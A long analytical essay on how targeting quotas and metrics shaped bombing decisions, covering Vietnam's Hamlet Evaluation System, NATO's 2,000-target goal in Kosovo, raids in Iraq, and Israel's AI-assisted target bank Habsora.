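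Even a perfect count of trucks would not have shown whether the bombing achieved its objective, which was to limit what the communists could do in South Vietnam. Momyer took the absence of a major attack in the spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing had worked. A year later North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, defended the campaign by suggesting that the bombing might have worked so well that Hanoi had to attack before its stocks in the South ran out. By this reasoning, both a quiet spring and an invasion count as signs of success, so neither can test whether the bombing worked. Gilster also recognised that Hanoi decided when to fight and could wait until it had enough supplies. Nalty concludes that the bombing did little more than inconvenience the enemy.

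The sensors also influenced what the campaign attacked. North Vietnamese soldiers mostly walked south on separate paths, and a seismic sensor could detect footsteps from at most 165 feet away, or less in rainforest. Trucks were much easier to detect, so the Air Force concentrated on them for most of the war. But North Vietnam's allies supplied the trucks and much of the cargo. Nalty argues that destroying a truck therefore largely hurt Moscow or Beijing, and that killing soldiers would have hurt Hanoi directly.

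### How a computer graded a hamlet

In South Vietnam, the Hamlet Evaluation System rated each hamlet's security. American district advisers at first used their own judgement to assign letter grades, from A for very secure to E for very insecure. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground. The United States then hired a consulting firm to design a more objective method, in which advisers answered 169 monthly or quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy.

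The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group it began by treating the five grades, A to E, as equally likely, then updated their probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If an answer was common in secure hamlets and rare in insecure ones, the probability of an A went up. The computer gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, calculated the average weighted by the probabilities, and rounded it to the nearest whole grade. Finally it combined the 19 rounded grades, two or three at a time, into a single letter.

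The rounding makes the system useful for research. Suppose there were only two groups of questions, and two hamlets both scored 4.7 on the first group but 4.50 and 4.49 on the second. Both scores of the hamlet with the 4.50 round up to an A, so its overall grade is A. The other hamlet has an A and a B, which the rules combine into a B. Conditions in the two hamlets are almost identical, but the planners saw only the letter grades.

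Planners considered several factors when they allocated air strikes, including hamlet security, enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. Dell and Querubin wanted to compare hamlets that had just missed a grade with hamlets that had just reached it. The computer had never printed the unrounded scores, so they had to recalculate them. They found the probabilities they needed in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The answers had survived on computer tapes that might have been destroyed if a court case involving IBM had not required them as evidence.

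In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for hamlets just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. Several checks suggest that the grade caused this difference. The two groups had similar levels of bombing and insurgent activity beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades as a trial but did not send them out, hamlets just below the thresholds received no extra strikes. The grade also did not affect where ground troops operated in the following quarter.

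### What the bombing did

If bombing is the only thing that changes at the threshold, its effect on an outcome is

*effect of bombing* = *jump in the outcome* ÷ *jump in bombing*

Take the probability that a village had an active squad of Viet Cong guerrillas. Over the rest of the American war, this ratio came to 1.03. Taken literally, bombing a hamlet every month instead of never would raise the probability by 103 percentage points, which is impossible, so the straight-line estimate cannot hold over the whole range. Dell and Querubin report the effect of average bombing, meaning strikes in 26 per cent of months. That gives 1.03 × 0.26, or about 27 points. Their other main results, on the same scale, were:

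| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Every post on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
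| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Allowing for the margin of error, the increase in guerrilla squads could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. Still, the squads' members were local people, so the increase suggests that bombing led to more recruitment and did not merely attract fighters from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that bombing one place made its neighbours safer.

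Advisers supplied much of this information and might have exaggerated the threat in bombed hamlets to justify the strikes, but military records and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers showed similar patterns. The main data also do not separate bombs from artillery shells. American ground troops later became more active near heavily bombed hamlets, so their firepower may account for part of the long-run effect.

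The estimates cover only hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade and would otherwise have left alone. These were marginal targets, the kind a planner adds when he still has sorties to use. The results do not apply to important targets backed by good intelligence, which planners would have bombed whatever the hamlet's grade, so the average strike could have been more effective than these. The results also may not hold in other wars. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in shelled villages.

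Bombing a hamlet made it less secure, which lowered its next grade and made another strike more likely, and each strike added to the number of sorties. This could happen without anyone manipulating the grades. David Donovan, a former adviser, claimed in a memoir that advisers inflated their answers to show progress, but grades tended to fall over the period that Dell and Querubin studied. It would also have been very difficult to push a hamlet just over a threshold, because the probabilities were secret and the unrounded scores stayed inside the computer. The grade does not seem to have suffered a Goodhart effect, since it still fell when security got worse. The mistake was assuming that bombing an insecure hamlet would make it more secure.

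### Soldiers and Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared the Marines' way of fighting with the Army's. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions until March 1970, and the Army commanded the region next to it. Army leaders favoured heavy firepower and search and destroy. Besides the body count, they measured days of battalion operations and ammunition fired. The Marines put small units into villages to work with local forces, and built schools, roads and hospitals. They also relied on output measures, but they counted the work done to win over the villages.

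The comparison used 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the two regions. Before the Marines arrived, hamlets on the two sides had suffered similar levels of Viet Cong attacks. Under the Marines, hamlets were an estimated 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence than those on the Army's side, and 48 points less likely to be attacked. Schooling and health care were also better on the Marines' side. But the Viet Cong's political organisation was just as active on both sides, and a combined index of security showed no statistically significant difference.

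In opinion surveys, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans. This evidence is weaker because too few surveyed hamlets lay close to the boundary, so the comparison had to include places up to 100 kilometres from it.

The Army and the Marines, on either side of the boundary, had different training, officers and habits as well as different measures of success. The Marines' better results therefore cannot show what would have happened if the Army had kept its tactics and changed only what it counted.

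## Target quotas and targeting rules from Kosovo to Iraq, 1998–2022

In South Vietnam, planners started with a quota of sorties and then looked for something to bomb with each one. By the late 1990s American doctrine prescribed the opposite order. In the *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998), setting objectives is the first and most critical step, and staff choose targets only once they know what the attacks must achieve. When NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999, its supreme commander told his staff to find 2,000 targets.

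### What a nomination had to show

The US Air Force wanted planners to answer eight questions about any objective: what they wanted the enemy to do, which enemy, how, why, to what degree, when and for how long, where, and whether the result was worth it. "Gain air superiority" was inadequate as an objective because it had no measurable criterion. A better version was to gain air superiority by cutting the enemy's strike sorties to fewer than ten a day.

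A criterion like this also helps planners decide when to stop. In an example from the same guide, 100 friendly sorties cut the enemy's sorties by 50 per cent, 200 cut them by 75 per cent, and 300 by 82 per cent, so the third hundred adds only 7 percentage points. Planners who wanted a 75 per cent cut would stop at 200 sorties, but they would have no reason to stop there if they had a sortie quota to meet.

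Each target's file had to include a statement of the target's significance, and staff had to check the target against a no-strike list. Later rules were more specific. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes a joint manual that requires whoever selects a target to explain how disabling it would harm the enemy's wider system and how the enemy would probably react. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires the effect of striking a target to be relevant to the commander's operational objectives.

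A target with a weak link to the objective could therefore fail at several points. An analyst might be unable to explain its significance, a validation board might reject the explanation, or the staff who merged the nominations might rank it too low to strike. But reviewers mostly see the file, not the place it describes. They can confirm that someone has written down a link to the objective, but such a link is easy to write if the objective is broad. Only an assessment after the strike can show whether the link was real, and by then the target has counted towards any quota.

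### Two thousand targets

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end Serb abuses against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Planners had expected two or three days of strikes on about 50 targets. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recounts what happened when Milosevic did not give in.

A week into the Kosovo air campaign, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had only 100 approved targets. He persuaded the alliance's governing council to let him attack some broad classes of target, such as air defences, at his own discretion, though the American, British and French governments still reviewed sensitive ones. He then told his staff to identify 5,000 candidate targets. His planners convinced him that Serbia did not have that many legitimate aim points, so he lowered the goal to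 2,000, which some of the planners later called "T2K".

In his memoir, Clark defended the figure as "a large round number", large enough to get NATO past its daily struggle over how many targets its governments would approve. On this account, he wanted a stock of targets to get around a political bottleneck, not a score for his planners, but they still had to meet the figure. One participant recalled that when officers asked Clark for targets to strike, he answered, "You don't get it. You develop the targets."

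Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air war, had estimated before it began that there were 250 to 300 "valid, solid military targets" in the area. Clark was asking for about seven times as many. A commander with a different kind of campaign in mind might have found more than Short did, but the gap suggests that planners would have to include many weaker targets.

Lambeth writes that the goal soon led NATO to target objects with no connection to Yugoslavia's military capability. Planners sometimes chose an aim point for little reason other than its safe distance from civilian homes. One officer said they had picked targets "based on nothing other than that they had been approved". General John Jumper, then commander of the US Air Force in Europe, called the practice "campaign-by-target-list management". NATO attacked refineries, factories and bridges one or two at a time, when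 it might have done more damage by attacking each system as a whole. However, it destroyed some bridges specifically to block the river below or cut the cables that ran across them.

The number was only one reason for this. Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, puts most of the blame on politicians, who approved fixed targets one at a time and had to keep 19 governments in agreement. He recalls that for the last ten days his orders were to attack only targets with a low risk of harm to civilians, and that nobody told him what effect the attacks should have on Milosevic. A former head of the American centre that analysed targets for senior commanders did not accept political limits as an excuse. He thought tight restrictions made it even more important to choose targets by their effects.

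The commanders also disagreed about which effects mattered. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, reports that Clark thought Milosevic's power rested on his ground forces and wanted to attack them. Short wanted to hit fixed targets because he doubted that aircraft could do serious damage to troops who had dispersed and hidden. He once gave the example of ten sorties sent to look for tanks in Kosovo. If the pilots found no tanks, they bombed a "dump target", such as a barracks that the enemy had left two weeks before. He said these strikes had no effect on ethnic cleansing.

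It is harder to show that the padding hurt NATO in the end, because Milosevic accepted its terms. Short calls this "victory by happenstance more than victory by design". Lambeth considers the bombing the most important cause of Milosevic's decision but lists other likely ones, including the loss of Russian support and the prospect of a ground invasion. He also thinks Milosevic's wealthy associates may have pressed him to settle because the bombing was ruining businesses they had a stake in. If so, bombing some targets of little military use did serve the campaign's objective, whether or not the planners intended this.

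The search for targets also led to better procedures. Lambeth dates the start of serious, methodical target development to this period, when planners began to sort possible targets into four levels by the risk to civilians and their property. Analysts could predict how far the blast from a given bomb would reach and how far broken glass would fly. Checks on civilian harm became more exact during the same weeks that the demand for quantity weakened the link between targets and objectives.

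### The embassy nomination

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped three satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing people inside and putting another 26 in hospital. The strike caused a diplomatic crisis with China and disrupted efforts to negotiate an end to the war. Political leaders then halted the bombing of Belgrade for two weeks.

The CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division nominated the target, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. The division had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in targeting, and this was the CIA's first nomination of the war. The Air Force's doctrine writers had warned in 1998 that if trained targeting staff did not do the whole job, well-meaning but undertrained groups would step in.

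The CIA had the right street address for the arms agency, but when its officials compared the address with overhead imagery, they picked the wrong building, a block north of the agency on the same street. Their 1992 map, though updated in 1997, did not show that the Chinese embassy had moved to that site in 1996.

None of the later checks caught the mistake, and the bombs hit where the crew had aimed them. Intelligence agencies kept a continually updated list of places not to strike, but it could help only if it included the embassy's new location. Nobody in the planning process rechecked the address against the chosen building. According to Short, military lawyers reviewed every NATO target at some level, but a lawyer who read this file would have seen an arms agency, a plausible military objective. A mid-level CIA analyst who knew the intended target raised questions but got no resolution.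 Working-level staff at the US European Command also had doubts, but these never reached their superiors.

Lambeth attributes the error "in considerable part" to Clark's pressure for 2,000 targets. He writes that this emerged later but does not name an inquiry that established it. Short calls the bombing "a failure of intelligence, not a targeting failure", since his crews hit what he had told them to hit. Defense Secretary William Cohen called it "an institutional error". Lambeth also reports that some people blamed a reorganisation in 1996 that merged the CIA's imagery centre into a Pentagon agency, after which many experienced analysts left. (China maintained that the attack was deliberate, in which case none of these explanations would matter. Lambeth finds this incredible, partly because the damage to NATO was so much greater than any possible gain.)

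Pressure for targets may explain why an office without the right experience was nominating targets at all, and perhaps why nobody took the time to settle the doubts, but it cannot explain why the map lacked an embassy that had been there for three years. The CIA might never have sent in the file without the demand for 2,000 targets, but the same demand would have produced a valid target if the map had been correct. In the 1991 Gulf War, planners had circled embassies in red on their maps, and American officials contacted foreign governments when they were unsure of a location. These precautions would have worked in Belgrade regardless of how many targets Clark wanted.

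After the bombing, NATO announced that people with first-hand knowledge of a target would have to review it. On the first day after strikes on Belgrade resumed, NATO aircraft accidentally damaged the Libyan embassy, the residences of three ambassadors and a hospital, where four civilians died. Confirming what a building is cannot prevent a bomb from missing it or damaging the building next door.

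### Strikes on leaders in 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 began with an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. Two F-117 stealth aircraft set out to bomb a building where the Americans thought he might be hiding. Three weeks later, US Marines were in central Baghdad, and Saddam and his sons had disappeared. American forces carried out 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in that campaign, and none killed its intended target.

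Those 50 strikes would look impressive as an output measure, but they also expose a gap in the doctrine's safeguards unrelated to quotas. A validation board could establish that an Iraqi leader was a lawful target and that killing him would serve the campaign, and still approve bombing a house he had left an hour earlier. A bridge's importance and location are separate and fairly stable facts, but the case for bombing a house to kill one man depends on where he is when the bomb lands.

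Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied how the air operations centre handled targets of this kind, which crews had to attack quickly before they moved. Royal Air Force officers led some shifts and American officers led others. Fyfe observed that the Americans pressed ahead, while the British reexamined the risks and benefits before approving a strike. He credited the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities" with calming a sometimes chaotic pace. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

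This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that a slower second look prevents mistakes, but the comparison is weak. Nobody assigned targets to shifts at random, and the British worked under tighter rules of engagement, so temperament and rules cannot be told apart. A shift that approves fewer strikes will also tend to have fewer accidents, even if each strike is just as risky. And serious accidents are rare. Suppose the British had led a fifth of the shifts and there had been five accidents in the whole campaign, scattered at random. The chance that all five fell on American-led shifts would be

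0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. A clean record under those conditions would say little about who was in charge.

### Joining the hunt in Anbar

In *Target Practice*, Jon Lindsay (2017), a political scientist and naval reservist, describes six months he spent in 2007–08 with the targeting staff at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar, a province of western Iraq. The force of about 400 people, many of them Navy SEALs, carried out more than 200 raids and took more than 300 prisoners in that time. Al-Qaeda had largely lost its hold on the province by then, and the 30,000 Marines responsible for Anbar had turned to security and reconstruction.

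The task force wanted to imitate the secretive Joint Special Operations Command, which had captured or killed as many as 12,000 suspected insurgents between 2003 and 2008, killing perhaps a third of them. The command repeated a cycle in which intelligence located a suspect, a raid captured or killed him, and his papers, telephone and answers under interrogation led to the next, more senior suspect.

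Lindsay found that the names of targets came first, from earlier SEAL teams, Marine units, Iraqi police, militias and informants, and that headquarters then wrote guidance that made the targets look deliberate. Officially, the commander's guidance was supposed to come first, and analysts would then look for the people whose removal would most disrupt the insurgency. Headquarters also kept a "top-ten" list, which it divided evenly among its three subordinate units to avoid any appearance of favouritism, although the insurgency was not equally active in their areas.

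The pressure on intelligence staff to produce targets came from the SEALs, who wanted raids, and from the staff's own wish to belong. No one seems to have set them a number to reach. Intelligence and support staff had lower status than the SEALs and spent their days at desks, but they could take part in the "hunt" by producing targets. Lindsay found that they were seldom forced to keep quiet about doubtful targets and more often censored themselves. Objections also became harder to make as a case progressed, because hours of work on a suspect made him seem more important. This was a very loose form of quota pressure, and abolishing any official count would not have removed it.

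The safeguards still existed, at least as paperwork. Every raid plan had to state the raid's expected effect and how local Iraqis might see it. These statements hardly changed from one plan to the next, and almost always said that the raid would "disrupt the insurgency" and "send a message". Units tended to submit their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to refuse. If headquarters questioned the intelligence, a unit could argue that the raid would be good practice for its Iraqi partners. Legal review depended on the reviewer, as one military lawyer had looked for reasons to stop missions while her successor looked for ways to approve them.

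Headquarters did worry about one kind of failure, the "dry hole", a raid that did not find its target. Dry holes wasted scarce helicopters and drones, and too many looked bad in the statistics sent to the next headquarters up. The SEALs therefore paid much more attention to whether a suspect would be at home than to whether he was the right man to go after. A raid could count as a success if it captured a minor figure, or even an innocent one, as long as his name was on the file. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern.

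The task force could not easily have found out whether its raids helped. Its spreadsheet of missions had no field for the target's name and recorded little about outcomes. Its file server held more than a million files, and about half of the 526 that arrived on an average day were duplicates. Headquarters measured interrogators by convictions, which gave them no credit for leads to new suspects, although the method relied on those leads to turn one raid into the next. After a raid, a unit moved on to the next target in its stack, regardless of that target's quality.

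Lindsay does not accuse the task force of hiding its results, and he could not measure the effect of the raids himself. Violence in Anbar had fallen to its lowest level since the war began, but historians still argue over how much of the drop was due to the raids, the additional American troops sent in 2007, or the local tribes that turned against al-Qaeda. The case therefore does not show that the raids failed. Lindsay's job was to promote work with the tribes, and he admits that he often lost that argument, so he was not a neutral observer. Security rules also kept him from making recordings or describing particular operations.

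He later expanded the study into a chapter of *Information Technology and Military Power*, and the book's reviewers disagreed about how much the Iraq case proves. Grossman introduces three of them in *Book Review*. Derek Reveron wanted a comparison with conventional forces in the same place and time, which would have helped separate the influence of SEAL culture from that of Anbar or the software. Susan Landau found the chapter too detailed and less compelling than others, while Jacquelyn Schneider thought it particularly useful for understanding how a unit's identity filters its information. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XII-9*, two more reviewers objected that the reasons for choosing the book's cases were unclear.

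Another chapter, on American drone operations, is more hopeful. In Grossman's summary, the people who used the systems changed how they worked, targeting became more accurate, and casualties fell. So staff who handle targets every day can correct their own methods, although those in Anbar put most of their ingenuity into making the next raid possible.

### Would better metrics have helped in Kosovo?

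By the 2020s defence analysts were themselves studying Goodhart's law. Michael Stumborg and Timothy Blasius of CNA (the Center for Naval Analyses), an American research organisation, helped write a 2022 report on how to recognise and reduce the manipulation of measures. CNA's *Better Metrics for Better Analyses* (2023), a podcast episode about that report, uses civilian examples: search engine optimisation, airline schedules and standardised tests. An airline can get more of its flights to arrive "on time" by publishing longer flight times.

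Manipulation is a good description of some of the Vietnam body counts but fits Kosovo less well. Clark's planners do not seem to have faked any targets. They told him that 5,000 was impossible and filled the shorter list with real objects, some of which had little to do with the war. The CIA's nomination was an honest mistake. An auditor looking for false entries would probably have passed nearly all of the list.

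Clark might have done more by also asking how many of the 2,000 targets served each objective, which would have made the weak ones harder to hide. But he and Short disagreed about what would move Milosevic, so they would have sorted the same list differently, and harried staff could have filled in an objective column as mechanically as the SEALs filled in theirs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, giving the checking to people who are not judged by volume, was partly in place. The CIA analyst and the European Command staff had noticed that something was wrong with the embassy file. They needed a rule that no strike could go ahead until the officer approving it had heard their doubts, and Clark could have made that rule while keeping all 2,000 targets.

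## Israel's target bank and the unit built to fill it, 2006–2023

NATO's planners had to find Clark's 2,000 targets after the Kosovo war had begun. The Israeli army, which had run short of targets in its own wars, tried to research them in advance. In 2019 it set up a unit of several hundred people to do this, and by 2021 the unit was using an automated target generator called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel".

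### Running out of targets

When Israel went to war with the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah in July 2006, its air force worked from a pre-set bank of targets in southern Lebanon, Egozi reported for FlightGlobal. The army had only dozens of vetted targets when the war began, according to The Irish Times' *Israel and Hizbullah carry lessons of 2006 stalemate into battle* (2024).

It is less clear that a shortage of targets hurt Israel in 2006. Benjamin Lambeth reports in *Behind Israel's 2006 War With Hezbollah* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) that the air force struck some 7,000 approved targets in 34 days. If both figures are right, staff found nearly all of those targets during the fighting. Israel still did not recover its two captured soldiers or remove Hezbollah from southern Lebanon, the main goals Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had declared. Lambeth blames goals that no acceptable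 amount of force could achieve, and does not mention a lack of targets. The army nevertheless built a bigger target bank, and thousands of vetted targets were central to the "victory doctrine" that Aviv Kochavi, then its chief of staff, described in 2020.

The complaint is much clearer for Gaza, the Palestinian territory that the armed movement Hamas has controlled since 2007. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation from November 2023 with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It also gives the number of targets that Israel struck in earlier operations:

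| Operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force, carrying out 100 to 200 strikes a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The 2021 operation was almost over by then, but the 2014 war lasted another month.

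An Israeli airman described that month to the *Independent*. He said people in the air force asked why the campaign was still going on "because the bank was finished", and that their orders were to keep dropping bombs to "make noise" (Trew, 2020, *How Israel is 'bombing Gaza blind' with old intelligence*). In the last four days of the war the army destroyed four multi-storey buildings, which Israeli security officials explained as pressure on Hamas to accept a ceasefire. The timing fits a shortage of better targets, but the army might have bombed the buildings anyway.

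The airman's account supports a serious argument for a larger target bank. If a government will keep bombing after the good targets run out, having more good targets means fewer pointless strikes. The argument fails if a shortage of targets would push the government towards a ceasefire, because a larger bank would then prolong the war. In 2014 the shortage does not seem to have stopped the bombing.

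Simple arithmetic shows why the army cared so much about the rate at which it found targets. Suppose a bank holds *S* targets when a war starts, the air force strikes *a* of them a day, and analysts add *g* a day. The bank then lasts

*S* ÷ (*a* − *g*) days

A bank of 3,000 targets lasts 20 days at 150 strikes a day if analysts add nothing, and 60 days if they add 100 targets a day. If they add targets at least as fast as the army strikes them, the bank never runs out. In 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank told the *Jerusalem Post* that the army could, for the first time, produce targets faster than it attacked them. But this calculation treats all targets as equal, so the bank can stay full while the targets in it get worse.

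### Old targets in the bank

A second airman, an air force intelligence worker whom Trew calls "A", explained the official procedure. Researchers needed two independent types of intelligence to propose a target. Senior officers approved it, weapons experts planned the strike, and lawyers advised on sensitive cases. Each target had a use-by date, after which researchers had to find two new sources to keep it in the bank.

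In practice, A said, there were too many targets for the number of researchers, and some went unchecked for more than a year. Superiors usually assigned researchers to look for new targets, and the researchers preferred that work too. Trew writes that research teams were under pressure to create new targets and were rewarded for doing so, though she does not say what the reward was. Targets were rarely removed from the bank, even when conditions on the ground had changed. The army declined to comment on these allegations, except to say that it had "a detailed organisational structure in which decisions are made".

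Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this imbalance, because adding a target makes the bank larger, while carefully rechecking one leaves it the same size or makes it smaller.

The imbalance is harder to connect to a particular mistake. Human Rights Watch (2020) documented an Israeli strike near Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza, that killed two brothers, two women and five boys on 14 November 2019. *Haaretz* cited defence officials who said the military had used outdated intelligence. The army told Trew that it had designated the site as a militant compound only that June and had vetted it several times, most recently a few days before the strike. Satellite images showed structures there since at least 2008, which supported the family's account that they had lived there for over a decade. If the army's account is right, its analysts rechecked the target and still missed the people living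 there, so more frequent checks of the same kind might not have saved them. Neither of Trew's airmen had worked on this strike.

Trew published these accounts in February 2020, more than a year before the first reported use of Habsora in war. If the airmen are right, the preference for new targets over old ones did not begin with the software.

### Fifty a year and a hundred a day

Supporters of automation thought the main limit was how fast people could work. One of them, Yossi Sariel, took command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in February 2021 and published *The Human-Machine Team* that year under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.". According to Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Sariel argued that in wartime AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He imagined target banks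 holding the names, locations and habits of thousands of suspects, and expected AI to be able to replace 80 per cent of foreign-language analysts within five years.

Software that finds candidate targets faster gives the people who approve them more to do, so the army must either add reviewers or shorten the reviews. According to the Post, analysts in the war that began in October 2023 spent between three minutes and five hours on each recommendation. At 100 recommendations a day, that would take between 5 and 500 hours of work. A unit with hundreds of staff could do even 500 hours of review a day if enough of them were qualified, so 100 recommendations a day would not have forced analysts to rush.

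The figure of 100 comes from Kochavi. In June 2023, a few months after he retired, he told Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza (*IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*). He said that the new unit produced 100 a day in the May 2021 operation and that the army attacked half of them.

Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase, but the starting figure is doubtful. At 50 a year, filling a bank of 3,000 would have taken 60 years, yet Trew's sources described thousands of banked targets in early 2020. In +972's translation of the interview, Kochavi says only that "there were times" when the army found 50 a year, so he may have chosen an unusually slow period. He was also comparing a whole year with a day of war, when fighters are easier to find because they move about and fire rockets.

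Other estimates of the gain are much smaller. In JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'*, an account of a speech in late 2022, Kochavi himself said that the army now found a year's worth of targets "in a month or two", depending on the front, which is a gain of 6 to 12 times. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, gives an estimate from Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting. He said that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and thought that Habsora and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. By his figures the gain is between 50 and 120 times, but the systems' targets were suggestions that somebody still had to check, whereas the officers' targets were finished.

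The software's contribution in 2021 is also uncertain. Kochavi's figures imply at most about 550 attacks on the new unit's targets over the 11 days. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that data science had helped the army hit 450 targets, while Brumfiel attributes about 200 to Habsora. These figures may measure different things, but all are well below the 1,500 targets Israel struck, so most of the targets in what some officers called the first AI war seem to have come from other sources.

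Kochavi treated the numbers as proof of success. A senior general had once told him, "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars." After the 2021 operation, Kochavi asked him, "So, what were you saying?" But the general was talking about winning wars, and the number of targets measures only output.

In his 2022 speech, Kochavi offered as evidence of outcomes that military force had given southern Israel two of its quietest years and that Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks. But quiet on the border was a poor measure of what Hamas intended. In October 2023, Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people.

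His argument about precision does not depend on the number of targets. He described a strike on ammunition stored on one floor of a seven-storey building, in which the building stayed standing and no civilians were hurt. If software sorts the raw data, analysts can use the time they save to learn more about each target, including who lives there, or to produce more targets, and their choice will depend partly on what their superiors reward.

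### What Habsora does

The Intelligence Directorate established the new unit in March 2019. Its English names include the Targets Center, the Targeting Directorate and the Targets Administrative Division. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the unit was meant to build up a bank of targets before a conflict so that the air force would not run out after a few weeks. The Post places the targets centre at Nevatim, an air base in southern Israel, and reports that commanders called its departments "AI factories". Before the 2023 war, analysts worked under a two-source rule like the one A described, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the bank.

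The Post's sources described the software most fully. Drones, aircraft, underground seismic sensors and intercepted communications supply the raw data, which the army combines with phone numbers, social media profiles, lists of contacts and captured or intercepted documents. Hundreds of algorithms each look for something specific. One searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools could do a week's work in 30 minutes. Habsora merges the algorithms' estimates and recommends coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank.

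Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and the army has confirmed much less. On 2 November 2023 it said that Habsora "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and that a human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. It has since objected to the idea that its tools generate targets. Brumfiel notes that no outsider knows exactly what data the system uses, but he lists likely data sources suggested by Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes American military cooperation with Israel.

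Accounts also differ on what Habsora recommends. Human Rights Watch (2024) says it lists buildings and other structures, while another program, Lavender, rates people. Mimran included individual fighters among Habsora's targets, and +972's sources said that it recommends attacks on the homes of suspected militants. These descriptions overlap because a strike on a house can be an attempt to kill someone who lives there. The army has not published the system's threshold, how it weighs different kinds of evidence, or its precision.

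When Misztal's institute reviewed the 2021 operation, it found that the software had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of candidates that analysts had examined and rejected, because the army had not kept records of them. If most known weapons stores in the training data had lorries parked outside at night, software trained only on those stores could not learn that bakeries do too. With records of rejected candidates, it could have learned the difference. Misztal hoped that the army had since fixed this.

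The army said it wanted a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, but this standard would not necessarily reveal such a flaw. Agreement between two independent judgements is some evidence that a target is valid. But if the analyst has seen Habsora's answer, or Habsora learned from that analyst's earlier choices, the two can easily share the same mistake.

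Noah Sylvia of RUSI at first doubted that Habsora was as sophisticated as reported, because a system that could weigh many kinds of evidence, produce a finished target and estimate civilian deaths would have been far ahead of anything else in use. He also thought commanders would require so much human checking before they trusted it that they would lose some of the time it saved. He thought it more likely that the software found patterns and flagged places for attention, and that people created the targets. He expected even such software to speed up the work.

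Some months later he partly revised this view. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he writes that later reports, particularly on Lavender, had challenged many assumptions, though nobody could verify them without access to the army's systems. By then he was more concerned about how the army used its tools, which he thought had expanded and sped up targeting instead of refining it. This criticism depends little on how advanced Habsora is, because even a simple search tool can fill a list faster than people can check it.

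### How many targets we manage to generate

The most direct evidence of quota pressure in the new unit comes from one anonymous source who worked there. The source told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, as in a factory, with no time to look into them deeply, and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

The quotation is evidence that at least one insider believed the unit's superiors judged it by its output. The source introduced the remark as "the view", which suggests that colleagues shared the belief, but did not say who did the judging or what happened to those who produced too few targets. The quotation does not establish that the army had a written evaluation rule or a daily quota, or that the count affected anyone's promotion. It is also undated, so it could describe the years before October 2023, the first weeks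 of the war, or both.

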